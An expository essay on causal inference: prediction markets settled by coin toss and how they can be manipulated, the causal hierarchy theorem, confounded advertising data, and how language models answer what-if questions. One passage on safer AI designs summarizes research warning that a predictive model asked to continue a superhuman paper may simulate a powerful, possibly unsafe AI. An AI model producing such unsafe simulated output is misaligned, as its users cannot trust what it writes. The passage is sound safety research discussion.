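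In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, every indication is right two times out of three. An expert who starts at even odds and gets a favorable indication then gives the product a two-thirds chance of success. The chance that the company's indication is also favorable is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 56%, so reporting 56% reveals that the expert's indication was favorable. A company with no indication of its own can give one expert a share of the profits and use that expert's indication as the proxy. It can also get a proxy by paying two experts when their reports match, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. The simulations covered only the case in which the company has its own indication. The simulated experts learned to do about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information.

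The design assumes that the indications err independently. If the company and all its experts had formed their views from the same record of rescues and failures, they would agree that rescues are dangerous, and the scheme would pay them for agreeing. Deciding some rescues by coin toss would expose the mistake, because some bets would then depend on what happened to banks that were rescued by chance.

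### The cost of bad decisions and idle money

In the bank example, deciding 500 cases by coin flip causes only between seven and eight more failures than leaving them to the regulator. The finance ministry caused 487 additional failures when it misread the record and banned rescues. A 5% random veto causes about 24 additional failures, more than the coin, because it withholds rescues from the banks that benefit most. But the veto saves the money for 155 rescues, while the coin pays for about 95 more than the regulator would have chosen. Hanson's preference for vetoes makes sense if changes are costly or usually bad. But the critic of futarchy points out that what counts as a change is partly a convention. In a slump, rejecting a stimulus amounts to adopting a bold policy of letting firms go under.

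For some decisions, any randomness is unacceptable. Dynomight, for example, hopes that NATO will not decide on a no-fly zone by rolling dice. Other decisions belong to someone who has not agreed to leave them to chance. In the comments on the LessWrong post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, one person worries that Apple might sue them and wants to know how likely Apple would be to win if it did, but they cannot make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

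The winner of a nearly tied election is almost random even though nobody randomizes it, so Hanson has suggested election markets whose bets stand only if the vote is that close. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a near tie can have effects of its own. Suppose the market is about the risk of war, and one candidate tends to cast doubt on elections. If the rival wins narrowly, riots may follow, and hostile countries may take advantage of them to start a war. The market would then make the rival look more dangerous, even if the rival is the safer choice in most circumstances.

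Randomness also ties up traders' money. Suppose a contract on coin-settled rescues trades at 15 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 12.7. To sell one, she has to set aside 85 cents to cover a possible payout. She expects to make 2.3 cents if the bet stands, but it stands only one time in 40. Her average gain is under 0.06 cents, less than 0.07% of the money she has locked up, perhaps for years. She would earn more from government bonds, so the price may stay wrong.

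If an organizer opens 1,000 markets and announces that all but one, drawn at random, will refund their bets, a trader can use the same dollar in every market, because only one of those bets will stand.

### Buying a high price

The critic's strongest objection to coin-settled markets is that they make manipulation cheap. Suppose a government has to give a contract to either Pork, Inc. or Honest Little Guy, LLC, and the second would do the better job. The market's bets stand 1% of the time, and then a coin picks the firm. The other 99% of the time, everybody gets a refund and officials choose the firm with the higher price about 80% of the time. If Pork keeps its own price higher by buying its own contracts, it wins the work 79.2% of the time this way and risks its stake only 0.5% of the time. If B is what the contract pays and L is Pork's stake, its average gain is

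0.99 × 0.80 × B − 0.005 × L

This is positive until L reaches about 158 times B, which the critic rounds to 160.

The multiple depends on questionable assumptions. If officials give the work to the lower-priced firm the other 20% of the time, Pork already had some chance without cheating, and the multiple falls to 119. The formula also counts the whole payment as gain, although Pork has to do the work. With a 10% profit margin, the multiple falls further to 12. But the formula also assumes that Pork loses its entire stake whenever the bets stand. If it paid 70 cents for contracts worth 60 cents, it would lose only a seventh, which brings the multiple back up to 83. Under any of these assumptions, Pork can afford to stake far more than the contract for the work is worth.

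An honest trader who wanted to push the price back would need to put up as much money as Pork and would profit only when the bets stood. The critic concludes from this that no payout rule can both reveal causal effects and let people act on them, because traders will price in any regular use of the market's forecasts.

That conclusion is too strong. A coin-settled contract pays only when the coin decides, so what officials do on the other 99 occasions does not change its value to someone who only wants to profit from trading. Chen and colleagues proved that payments can encourage truthful forecasts that are useful for decisions, assuming the forecasters have no stake in which option wins. Pork-barrel spending violates this assumption. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studied the same problem using the example of a weather forecaster who advises a mayor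 on whether to hold a ceremony in the park, and whose relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor can give the forecaster a reason to be honest by adding a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision, but only if she knows how large that interest is. If she has only a rough idea, Boutilier's method can limit how far the forecaster will lie but cannot rule out lying.

A reader of the critic's article suggested a way for honest traders to match Pork's money. A provider would sell claims that pay $1 only if the bets stand and the coin picks a particular option. If that happens 0.5% of the time, a claim should cost about half a cent, and the trader could use it as collateral in place of a full dollar. To bet $1 million against Pork, a trader would need $5,000 worth of claims. If the price was 10% too low, the bet would gain $100,000 in the 0.5% of cases where it stood, or $500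 on average. That is a 10% return on the $5,000, and the return would be the same however rarely the bets stand. The provider could keep only modest reserves by selling claims on many markets that are unlikely to pay out together.

The critic had already rejected a simpler version, in which traders place orders without any money behind them, because losers could refuse to pay. Lottery collateral avoids this problem because a provider with real reserves backs every bet. Pork can still buy the same claims, but lottery collateral makes its overpriced contracts worth betting against, and the more Pork spends to push the price up, the more other people can earn by pushing it down. Whether enough of them would do so is an empirical question that depends on how many people outside Pork know which firm is better.

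### Markets on the results of experiments

Dynomight also proposes that research funders collect 100 designs for large randomized trials, open a market on the result of each, and fund a random 5% of them. Bets on those five would pay out, everyone else would get refunds, and the funders would use the prices to pick another ten trials to run. Drawing the first five at random matters because if the funders chose trials that looked promising, traders would take a trial's funding as evidence that the treatment works.

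A blogger tried something similar on a very small scale, opening play-money markets on several randomized self-experiments and then running two of the experiments. One tested the Pomodoro method (working in timed bursts with breaks) and the other tested vitamin D3. A market's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast scores −0.69. The two markets scored −0.326 and −0.333, so each gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%.

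This is better than guessing, but there are only two results. Someone who picked a side at random in each market and gave it 72% would do as well one time in four. The blogger calculated that the scores were worth 0.868 bits of evidence in favor of futarchy, which would multiply the odds by about 1.8, but admitted choosing the assumptions to get a pleasing answer. Nobody stood to gain much by moving these prices, so the scores have no bearing on the problem with Pork.

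## Can a model trained on records of the past know what an intervention would do?

Making decisions at random creates new records, but a predictor usually has only old ones. A machine learning system may have billions of them, but more records don't help if they all leave out information needed to predict an intervention's effect.

In the first of the two earlier models of the 10,000 banks, a hidden weakness causes both rescues and failures. In the second, all banks are alike, the regulator chooses at random which ones to rescue, and the alarm that rescues cause makes banks fail.

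| | Hidden weakness | Harmful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among rescued banks | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Failures among the others | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Failures if someone imposes a rescue | 12.7% | 31.2% |
| Failures if someone withholds one | 19.4% | 7.0% |
| Effect of a rescue | −6.7 points | +24.2 points |

Training rewards a model for predicting the records well, and these two models predict them equally well. They would also predict next year's records equally well, as long as the regulator kept acting the same way. Records of a billion banks would make the first two rows more precise, but the two models would still predict equally well.

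Many other models fit the records too, because nobody sees what would have happened to each bank under the other action. If none of the 6,900 banks left alone would have failed with a rescue, then rescuing every bank would lead to 967 failures, or 9.7%. If all of them would have failed, the rate would be 78.7%. By the same reasoning, the failure rate without rescues is somewhere between 4.9% and 35.9%. The effect of a rescue could therefore be anything from −26.2 to +73.8 percentage points. With two actions and two outcomes, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so we cannot tell from such records alone whether an action helps or harms.

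### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable and hidden background variables that feed into the equations. Such a model determines the answers to questions at three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. P(fail | rescue) belongs to the first layer and P(fail | do(rescue)) to the second. The third covers questions such as whether a particular bank that failed after a rescue would have survived without one.

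A layer "collapses" into the one below if every model that agrees on the lower layer must also agree on the higher one. According to the theorem, a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of showing a collapse. The layer for doing never collapses into the layer for seeing in any model.

The proof of that step takes any given model and builds a different one that produces the same records. If some variables in the original model influence each other, the new model has a single hidden variable that sets all the visible ones, so none of them affects any other. For the banks, the hidden variable would have four settings, one for each combination of rescued or not and failed or not. In this third model, rescues have no effect, so 14.5% of banks fail whether or not anyone imposes a rescue. If the variables in the original model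 don't influence each other, the new model adds an influence that can't be detected from the records.

An example from the same chapter shows how an influence can stay hidden. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds recover with or without treatment, one recovers only if treated, and one never recovers. Doctors happen to treat the kind that never recovers and one of the two kinds that always recover. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. But three quarters of all patients would recover if everyone were treated, and only half if nobody were.

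The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the lower layer, so its conclusion holds even with more data or a better learning algorithm. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) makes this point about neural networks. Their ability to approximate almost any function doesn't help, because many networks fit the same observational data equally well but predict different effects for the same intervention.

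*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information about interventions can be missing from observations. One of its constructions amounts to a panel of 21 lights: a master light, ten in a middle row and ten in a bottom row. The master is on half the time. The middle lights copy it, and a bottom light is on if the master and all the middle lights wired to it are on. An onlooker only ever sees all the lights on or all of them off. That pattern takes one line to describe, and it gives no clue about which of the 100 possible wires between the rows exist. If the wires were chosen at random, no method of learning from observation, however long it ran, would have more than a one in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of getting all the answers about interventions right. But someone could find every wire by switching off each of the ten middle lights in turn and seeing how the rest behaved.

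Emadi chose this panel to make the gap large, and he presents his results as worst cases. He also shows that the gap shrinks to almost nothing if the causal graph is known, no hidden factor influences more than one variable, and every combination of values sometimes occurs.

### Adjusting for the confounder

Identification means showing that an interventional quantity can be calculated from the available data and stated causal assumptions. The most common route is the back-door adjustment formula. Pearl calls a path from the action to the outcome a back-door path if it starts with an arrow pointing into the action. The path rescue ← condition → failure is one. If a set of measured variables blocks every such path, and the action influences none of them, then

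P(fail | do(rescue)) = sum over conditions of P(fail | rescue, condition) × P(condition)

The right-hand side contains no do, so an analyst who has both the records and the regulator's books can compute it by counting. Among rescued banks, 960 of the 2,400 weak ones failed (40%), as did 7 of the 700 sound ones (1%). Weighting these rates by the shares of all banks that are weak (30%) and sound (70%) gives 12.7% again, and the same steps for banks without a rescue give 19.4%. Here the failure rates come from the records, whereas the truncated factorization took them from the stipulated mechanisms.

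The analyst can also use the books to decide between the first two models. If rescues did the harm and banks were otherwise alike, weak and sound banks that got a rescue would have failed at the same rate. But the hierarchy theorem also applies to records with three columns. If there were a second confounder, such as friends in government, the formula that adjusts for condition alone would give the wrong answer, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the three columns.

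The formula also needs both rescued and unrescued banks at every level of the confounder. If a regulator rescued every weak bank and no sound one, the records would contain no unrescued weak banks and no rescued sound ones. The analyst could not then calculate the effect, even with the right graph and the banks' books.

Even when nobody can measure the confounder, an analyst can sometimes use the graph to work out the effect of an intervention. The do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule gives the condition the graph must meet before the analyst may drop an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, or drop an intervention. The aim is an expression without do, which the analyst can calculate from records.

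Suppose the books are secret again, but a rescue has no effect if the money arrives late. Half of the payments are late because of paperwork unrelated to the bank's condition. A weak bank fails 20% of the time if the money is on time and 60% if it is late. A sound bank never fails if the money is on time and fails 2% of the time if it is late. On average, these rates are the same as in the original example. In the public records, 240 of the 1,550 banks that got the money on time failed (15.5%), as did 727 of the 1,550 that got it late (46.9%).

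The rules of the do-calculus justify using the late group to stand in for all the rescued banks as they would have been without help. If nobody got a rescue, the failure rate would be

0.31 × 46.9% + 0.69 × 7.0% = 19.4%

This is correct, although the analyst never saw a bank's books. The analyst cannot calculate the 12.7% for an imposed rescue from the records, because none of the banks the regulator left alone received timely money. The analyst can calculate the effect on the banks the regulator chose, which is 31.2% minus 46.9%, or −15.7 points.

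*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives procedures that are complete, meaning that they find a formula whenever one exists for the given graph. If the procedures fail, the analyst needs another assumption or an experiment.

### Facebook's advertising experiments

These methods give the right answer if the graph is right and the analyst has measured everything that matters. Checking how often both conditions hold in practice is hard because it requires an experiment on the same question. Facebook advertising provides many such experiments, because advertisers can run randomized trials of their ads. Facebook's system shows an ad to the users it predicts will respond, much as the regulator rescues the banks it thinks are weak.

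Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 such trials from late 2019 and early 2020, typically with several million users each. In each trial, the company had randomly chosen a control group that would not see the ad. The researchers set this group aside, as if the advertiser had never run a trial, and compared users in the remaining group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, such as age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of who would respond, then checked their results against those of the trials.

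They tried two methods. Matching sorts users by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compares those with similar chances. Double machine learning also predicts the outcome, and combines the two predictions in a way that limits the damage from errors in either. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among the people who saw it:

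| Action | Randomized trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and other final steps | 5% | 24% | 64% |

When the trial found a statistically significant effect, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the trial's estimate in 75% of cases, and the matching estimate did in 91%. With either method, the adjusted estimate was closer to the trial's than a raw comparison was in roughly four cases out of five, but the remaining bias was often several times as large as the effect.

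Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Which ad a user sees depends on an auction held at that moment, and Facebook doesn't keep most of what went into each auction. Like the predictor with the credit ratings, the analyst knows a lot of what the decision-maker knew, but most of the error remains. An earlier study of 15 Facebook trials by some of the same researchers had similarly concluded that "even good data prove inadequate to yield reliable estimates of advertising effects", as quoted in *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019).

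Adjustment is hard in advertising because the effects are small enough for a modest bias to outweigh them, and because the system that chooses who sees an ad uses unusually detailed information. The methods did better on campaigns aimed at new customers than on those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. A doctor's prescribing may be easier to model than Facebook's auctions. Still, few analysts who work from records have 5,000 measurements per person, and almost none can check their results against hundreds of trials.

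### Is ordinary probability enough?

Pearl has long argued that causal questions need a language beyond statistics. Some statisticians disagree. In a 2019 review of *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, Andrew Gelman doubts that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct", though he agrees with them on much else.

In December 2025, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner argued in *Position* that probabilistic modelling can answer any causal question without special notation, provided that the modeller writes down "the probability of everything", including the world in which somebody intervenes. In their aspirin example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also have longer headaches, so the records can show headaches lengthening with the dose even if doubling the dose would halve their length. A model of the records alone will repeat that pattern. Mlodozeniec, Krueger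 and Turner therefore also model a second world, in which somebody assigns the dose, and let the two worlds share some of their parts.

In the bank example, the two worlds would have the same proportion of weak banks (30%) and the same four failure rates. They would differ in how a bank comes to be rescued, which in the second world does not depend on its condition. Ordinary probability then gives 12.7% in the second world, without do-notation.

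The causal assumptions lie in the choice of which parts the two worlds share. A modeller who let them share P(fail | rescue) instead would get 31.2%. Both models are proper probability distributions and both fit the records. Probability theory has no rule for choosing between them, so anyone who prefers the first does so because of a belief about how banks fail. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that such questions need substantial assumptions, and they describe do as a convenient shorthand for a common way of relating the two worlds. They attribute most of the dispute to people using "statistical" to mean only associations among observed variables.

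On that reading, both sides agree that a purely predictive system can answer interventional questions if its predictions cover worlds in which someone intervenes. They also agree that the system needs some basis for relating those worlds to the recorded one.

### The prize and the frog

The mistake takes another form when a model trained on somebody's decisions begins to make decisions itself, rather than only answering questions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

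The model predicts perfectly. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, in line with its own prediction of what the expert would do. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in the box it picked and predicts a win with certainty. The right answer is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The back-door formula avoids it by weighting the two possible locations at one half each, whichever box the model picks:

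P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The same would happen if a model trained on the regulator's decisions took over the job without seeing the banks' books. It would rescue 31% of banks, more or less at random, and after each rescue it would raise its estimated probability that the bank was weak from 30% to 77.4%. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) had already stated the remedy: an agent should learn from its observations but draw no conclusions about its environment from its own past actions.

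The 2021 report tests this with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model isn't told which machine is best, and plays 20 rounds. When it treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on the wrong one in two runs out of three. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines at first and ended up mostly on the best one in all three runs.

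Six runs are more an illustration than a test, but the arithmetic shows why the first method gets stuck. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine when it is the best one as when it is not. So under the first method, each time the model plays machine 3, the odds that machine 3 is best, against any other given machine, rise sixfold. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third, so a losing round on machine 3 doubles them overall. Under the second method, the same loss divides them by three.

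Ortega and colleagues use two kinds of feedback to train a model that gets this right. In factual teaching, which they use for observations such as whether the machine pays out, the model makes a prediction and is scored against what happens. In counterfactual teaching, which they use for actions, the model gives probabilities for what the expert would do and draws its own action from them. That action goes into the history and determines what happens next. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then names the action they would have taken at that point, and the model is scored on the probability it gave that action.

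In the game with the boxes, the training histories now contain the model's own uninformed guesses, half of which lead to a frog. A model trained on these histories learns that picking a box wins half the time. It doesn't need a causal graph to learn this, because the training data contain interventions.

Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. If the expert in a recording opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Splicing in a recording where the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because in that case the prize was in box 2. This is the same obstacle as in the hierarchy theorem, and Ortega and colleagues point out that it would remain even with recordings of every possible sequence. They left open the problem of learning from demonstrations alone, noting only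 that it requires assumptions about the confounder.

They also list conditions under which the mistake does little harm. If the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, the model's own actions give it little false evidence. And in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, designers usually treat actions as choices from outside the model, which avoids the problem.

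### What text adds to records

A language model, an AI system trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, is harder to judge. It can make the same mistake in one way. The people who wrote the text knew things that the text doesn't mention, and when the model continues its own writing, it may treat its earlier words as evidence of such knowledge. The DeepMind report opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps insisting cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it.

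But text contains much more than a table of rescues and failures, including reports of randomized trials, accounts of how regulators decide, and plain statements that one thing causes another. Bareinboim and colleagues sum up their theorem by saying that answering a question at one layer takes knowledge from that layer or a higher one. A sentence reporting that hormone therapy raised the rate of heart disease in a trial is an observation in the training process, because it is a string of words that somebody wrote, but its content belongs to the second, interventional layer. The theorem therefore does not show that a language model must fail at interventional questions.

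Critics have doubted that this amounts to causal understanding. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", arguing that a model that answers a causal question correctly has picked up correlations among statements about causes and repeats those statements without grasping the mechanisms. Others reply that this kind of knowledge is what causal inference most often lacks. An analyst with the bank records needs to know that regulators read a bank's books before deciding, and a model trained on text about banking can supply that arrow of the causal graph whether or not it understands the mechanism.

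For a person who wants advice, whether the model is a "parrot" matters less than which statements it has available to repeat. If a good experiment has answered the question and the text reports the result, repeating it is right, as a medical handbook does. Repetition fails when the literature is wrong. If a language model had been trained only on text written by 2001, its training data would have included many claims that hormone therapy protects the heart. However well it predicted that text, it would not have produced the result of the 2002 trial.

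New decisions raise a similar difficulty. Nobody has written about the effect of rescuing a bank that got into trouble last week. A model has to work it out by applying the back-door formula, or something equivalent, to its general knowledge about banks and whatever it has read about this one. Current models have had mixed results on tests of this ability, and their answers also depend on how they interpret the question.

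### Predictors that weigh several theories

Some designs for safer AI would make the competing explanations explicit. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, so that its answers reflect how uncertain they are.

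Suppose such a system considers two theories of the bank records, hidden weakness and harmful rescues, and starts by finding them equally plausible. Both fit the records equally well, so no number of records will shift the weights. Asked for the chance of failure if someone imposes a rescue, the system should average the two answers and give (12.7% + 31.2%) / 2, or about 22%. For a withheld rescue it should give 13.2%. These figures favor withholding the rescue, which is the wrong choice if hidden weakness is the truth, but the system could also report that the two theories disagree about the sign of the effect. That report would be far more useful to a finance ministry than 31.2% alone, because it shows why the ministry should find out what the regulator's books contain.

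The system would still answer 31.2% if asked how often rescued banks fail, because both theories give that figure. Weighing theories makes an interventional answer possible, but it doesn't turn an observational question into an interventional one.

A second line of work deliberately relies on the observational reading. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider how to get useful work out of a system that only predicts, by giving it observations to condition on. For example, a user might give it the opening of an excellent research paper and let it predict the rest. The researchers' main worry is that if the paper is better than any human could write, the most likely explanation may be that a powerful AI wrote it. The system will then predict what such an AI would write, which may not be safe to read or use. As with inferring from a rescue that a bank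 is weak, the system correctly treats the opening as evidence about what produced it, although the user supplied it only to get a good paper.

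## How do language models read a what-if question?

A language model could in principle answer a what-if question on either reading, because its training text reports both experiments and everyday events. Most people who ask such a question do not say which reading they mean. Some of the best evidence about how a model answers in that case comes from marketing research, where firms have begun to sell surveys of simulated customers.

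### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a large language model (LLM), to act as a customer in a grocery store. The prompt named a product and its price, and the model had to answer "purchase" or "not purchase". They used 40 products from Walmart's website, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, and drew 50 answers at every price. For comparison, they asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans similar questions and chose each price at random.

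The people bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell. This inverted U remained when Gui and Toubia excluded the unusual case of a free product.

They also asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left open. When they raised only the product's price, the model also filled in higher values for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired. These things do go together in real stores, where a very cheap carton of milk may be about to expire. But a company that asks what would happen if it cut its price is asking about the same carton with the same expiry date. The model used the price as evidence about the carton, just as news of a rescue is evidence about a bank.

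When a language model simulates a customer, it makes up the customer's background, partly from the price in the prompt. Surveys of people don't have this problem because a respondent's income, memories and habits exist before the researcher picks a price. Researchers normally hide an experiment's design from participants, which is called blinding, so that people don't try to give the answers they think the researcher wants. Gui and Toubia argue that blinding brings confounding back when the participants are simulated.

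The study reports both the altered details and the implausible demand curve, but it doesn't show that the details account for the whole error. The benchmark consists of what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they would buy in a store.

### Why more detail helped only in part

Gui and Toubia next tried to adjust for the confounders by giving the model more facts. They had it generate 500 customers for each product, with details such as age, income and home state, and asked it about each customer at each price. The resulting curve was closer to the human one but still wrong.

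For Coca-Cola, they then also fixed the price of a competing brand at $8.26. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor, and otherwise did not. Real shoppers often don't notice the other price, or prefer one brand anyway. The model's answers showed the pattern psychologists call focalism, in which people give something more weight than they would in real life because a question draws attention to it. An analyst who adjusts old records can't cause this, because the shoppers have already made their choices, whereas in a simulation every added fact helps produce the choice.

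A second test measured the trade-off with data from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), for which Toubia and several colleagues repeated the pricing survey on people who had also answered hundreds of other questions. Gui and Toubia described these people to a model in increasing detail and compared its predictions with their actual choices. With 14 demographic facts, the predicted chance of a purchase was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how hard people find it to spend money cut the error to 9.7 points. The error then mostly grew, to 14.1 points once the prompt included risk aversion and 19.3 points with all 30 facts. They added the facts in only one order, so the test can't separate the effect of the list's length from the effect of particular facts.

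### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to the prompt. A question about a customer who sees a product at $5 could mean "what does the customer do when somebody sets the price to $5?" or "what does the customer do when the price happens to be $5?" These have different correct answers, so a model that gives one answer will be wrong under at least one reading, however capable it is.

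That proof doesn't show which reading a model will adopt. Gui and Toubia think the observational reading is likely because most training data are observational, and the inverted U fits that explanation. The proof assumes that the model has to commit to one answer, so it doesn't apply to a model that asks the user which question they meant.

Adding detail to a what-if question can even increase the number of ways to read it. In one example, a customer who has just read about sugar and health sees regular Coke at $4.99 with a soda tax. The experiment could be about the price, the article or the sugar content.

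Their remedy is to tell the model about the experimental design. In the new prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in predicting customer behavior, that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the randomization. They tested this on OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Error fell for every model, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell by about a quarter, from 53.2 points to 39.7.

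An error of 53.2 points is very large, since guessing 50% for every purchase could never be off by more than 50 points. Besides disclosing the randomization, the disclosed prompt replaced the role of a customer with that of a forecaster. It also revealed the regular price, which was the midpoint of a range from zero to twice that price. Either change might have helped without any mention of randomization.

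Trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, have moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models. In one case, relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. A comparison of two prompts is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the improvement is more convincing because it appeared in every model.

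Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, which means training it further on chosen examples. They used the human survey answers for three groups of products and tested the model on a fourth group, then repeated this until each group had served as the test. Some versions of the training examples disclosed the random prices and others did not. In a second round they mixed in 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which were no help with the survey question because they included no decisions not to buy. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

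| Training | Design hidden in the question | Design disclosed in the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey, design hidden | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey, design disclosed | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Survey and Amazon, design hidden | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Survey and Amazon, design disclosed | 14.5 | 12.0 |

Training on the survey reduced error far more than any change in wording. Because the survey prices were random, the link between price and purchase in the answers was already causal, and a model could reproduce it without information about the survey design. Disclosing the design mattered most when the training data were mixed. The model trained on both sources with the design hidden was off by 23.3 points, but disclosing the design only in the question cut this to 12.6. A company that trains a model on its own sales records and a few experiments would be in a similar position, although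 this test covers only one small model and one kind of survey.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Many other researchers have tested models on experiments with known results. An experiment's result is an interventional quantity, so these tests measure how close models come to the causal answer.

The best-known early test is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 treatment effects, and had GPT-4 simulate how the participants would respond. The predicted effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

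GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice their real size, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, on the version that *Nature* published in 2026. A correlation does not detect this error, because it measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects and stays the same if every prediction is doubled. According to Gui and Toubia, the overestimates made GPT-4's typical error large compared with that of human forecasters. Such forecasts could help a campaign choose between two messages, but the campaign could not rely on them to decide whether either message is worth its cost.

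These simulations also hid the design, yet they ranked treatments well, possibly because the treatments were mostly pieces of text. A paragraph that a researcher hands to a survey respondent reveals little about that respondent, whereas a price reveals a lot about the store and the product. None of these studies tested this explanation.

*Twin-2K-500* built a "digital twin" of each of its roughly 2,000 participants from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted individual answers 87% as accurately as people's own earlier answers do when researchers ask the same questions again. *Twin-2K-500* calls the replication of average treatment effects "generally good", but Gui and Toubia, who both worked on it, write that the simulations replicated only about half of these effects across 11 behavioral economics experiments.

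A model can predict survey answers well and still predict treatment effects badly. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement in one version of a survey and 64% in another, and a model predicts 62% for both. Each prediction is within two points, but the model misses the four-point effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) tested this with three models on an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers matched the real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the treatment effects. Choosing the models or prompts with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. The gap between the two kinds of accuracy was larger for behavior than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred what people would do from what people think.

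Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, have also been hard to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

Those results come mostly from GPT-4 and models of its generation. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much newer ones, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra. She gave them the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, which were nearly all randomized trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The studies ranged from AI tutoring in Sierra Leone to nursing home admissions. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only results that first became public after each model's reported knowledge cutoff. She also asked the models to flag any results they remembered.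 They flagged none in this sample, but they recognized some from papers she had already excluded because their results had been disclosed earlier.

GPT-6 Astra was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, a unit that makes different studies comparable. Most effects in economics are small, so always predicting zero is a reasonable strategy. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of each error comes from chance variation in the trials. In the studies where Vivalt could calculate and remove that part, Astra's squared error was about 62% lower than that of always predicting zero.

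The tendency to double effects seems to have gone. Vivalt fitted a line through the forecasts and the results, and its slope for the three newest models was between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean that the forecasts were the right size on average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained it only 65% of the time, and its forecasts also had the largest errors.

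Vivalt compared the models with a forecast pooled from older trials of similar programs, but not with human experts on the same questions. After she rescaled the older effects to the size of the new ones, the difference between Astra and the pooled forecast could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The sample also leaves out studies with vague plans, which may be harder to forecast.

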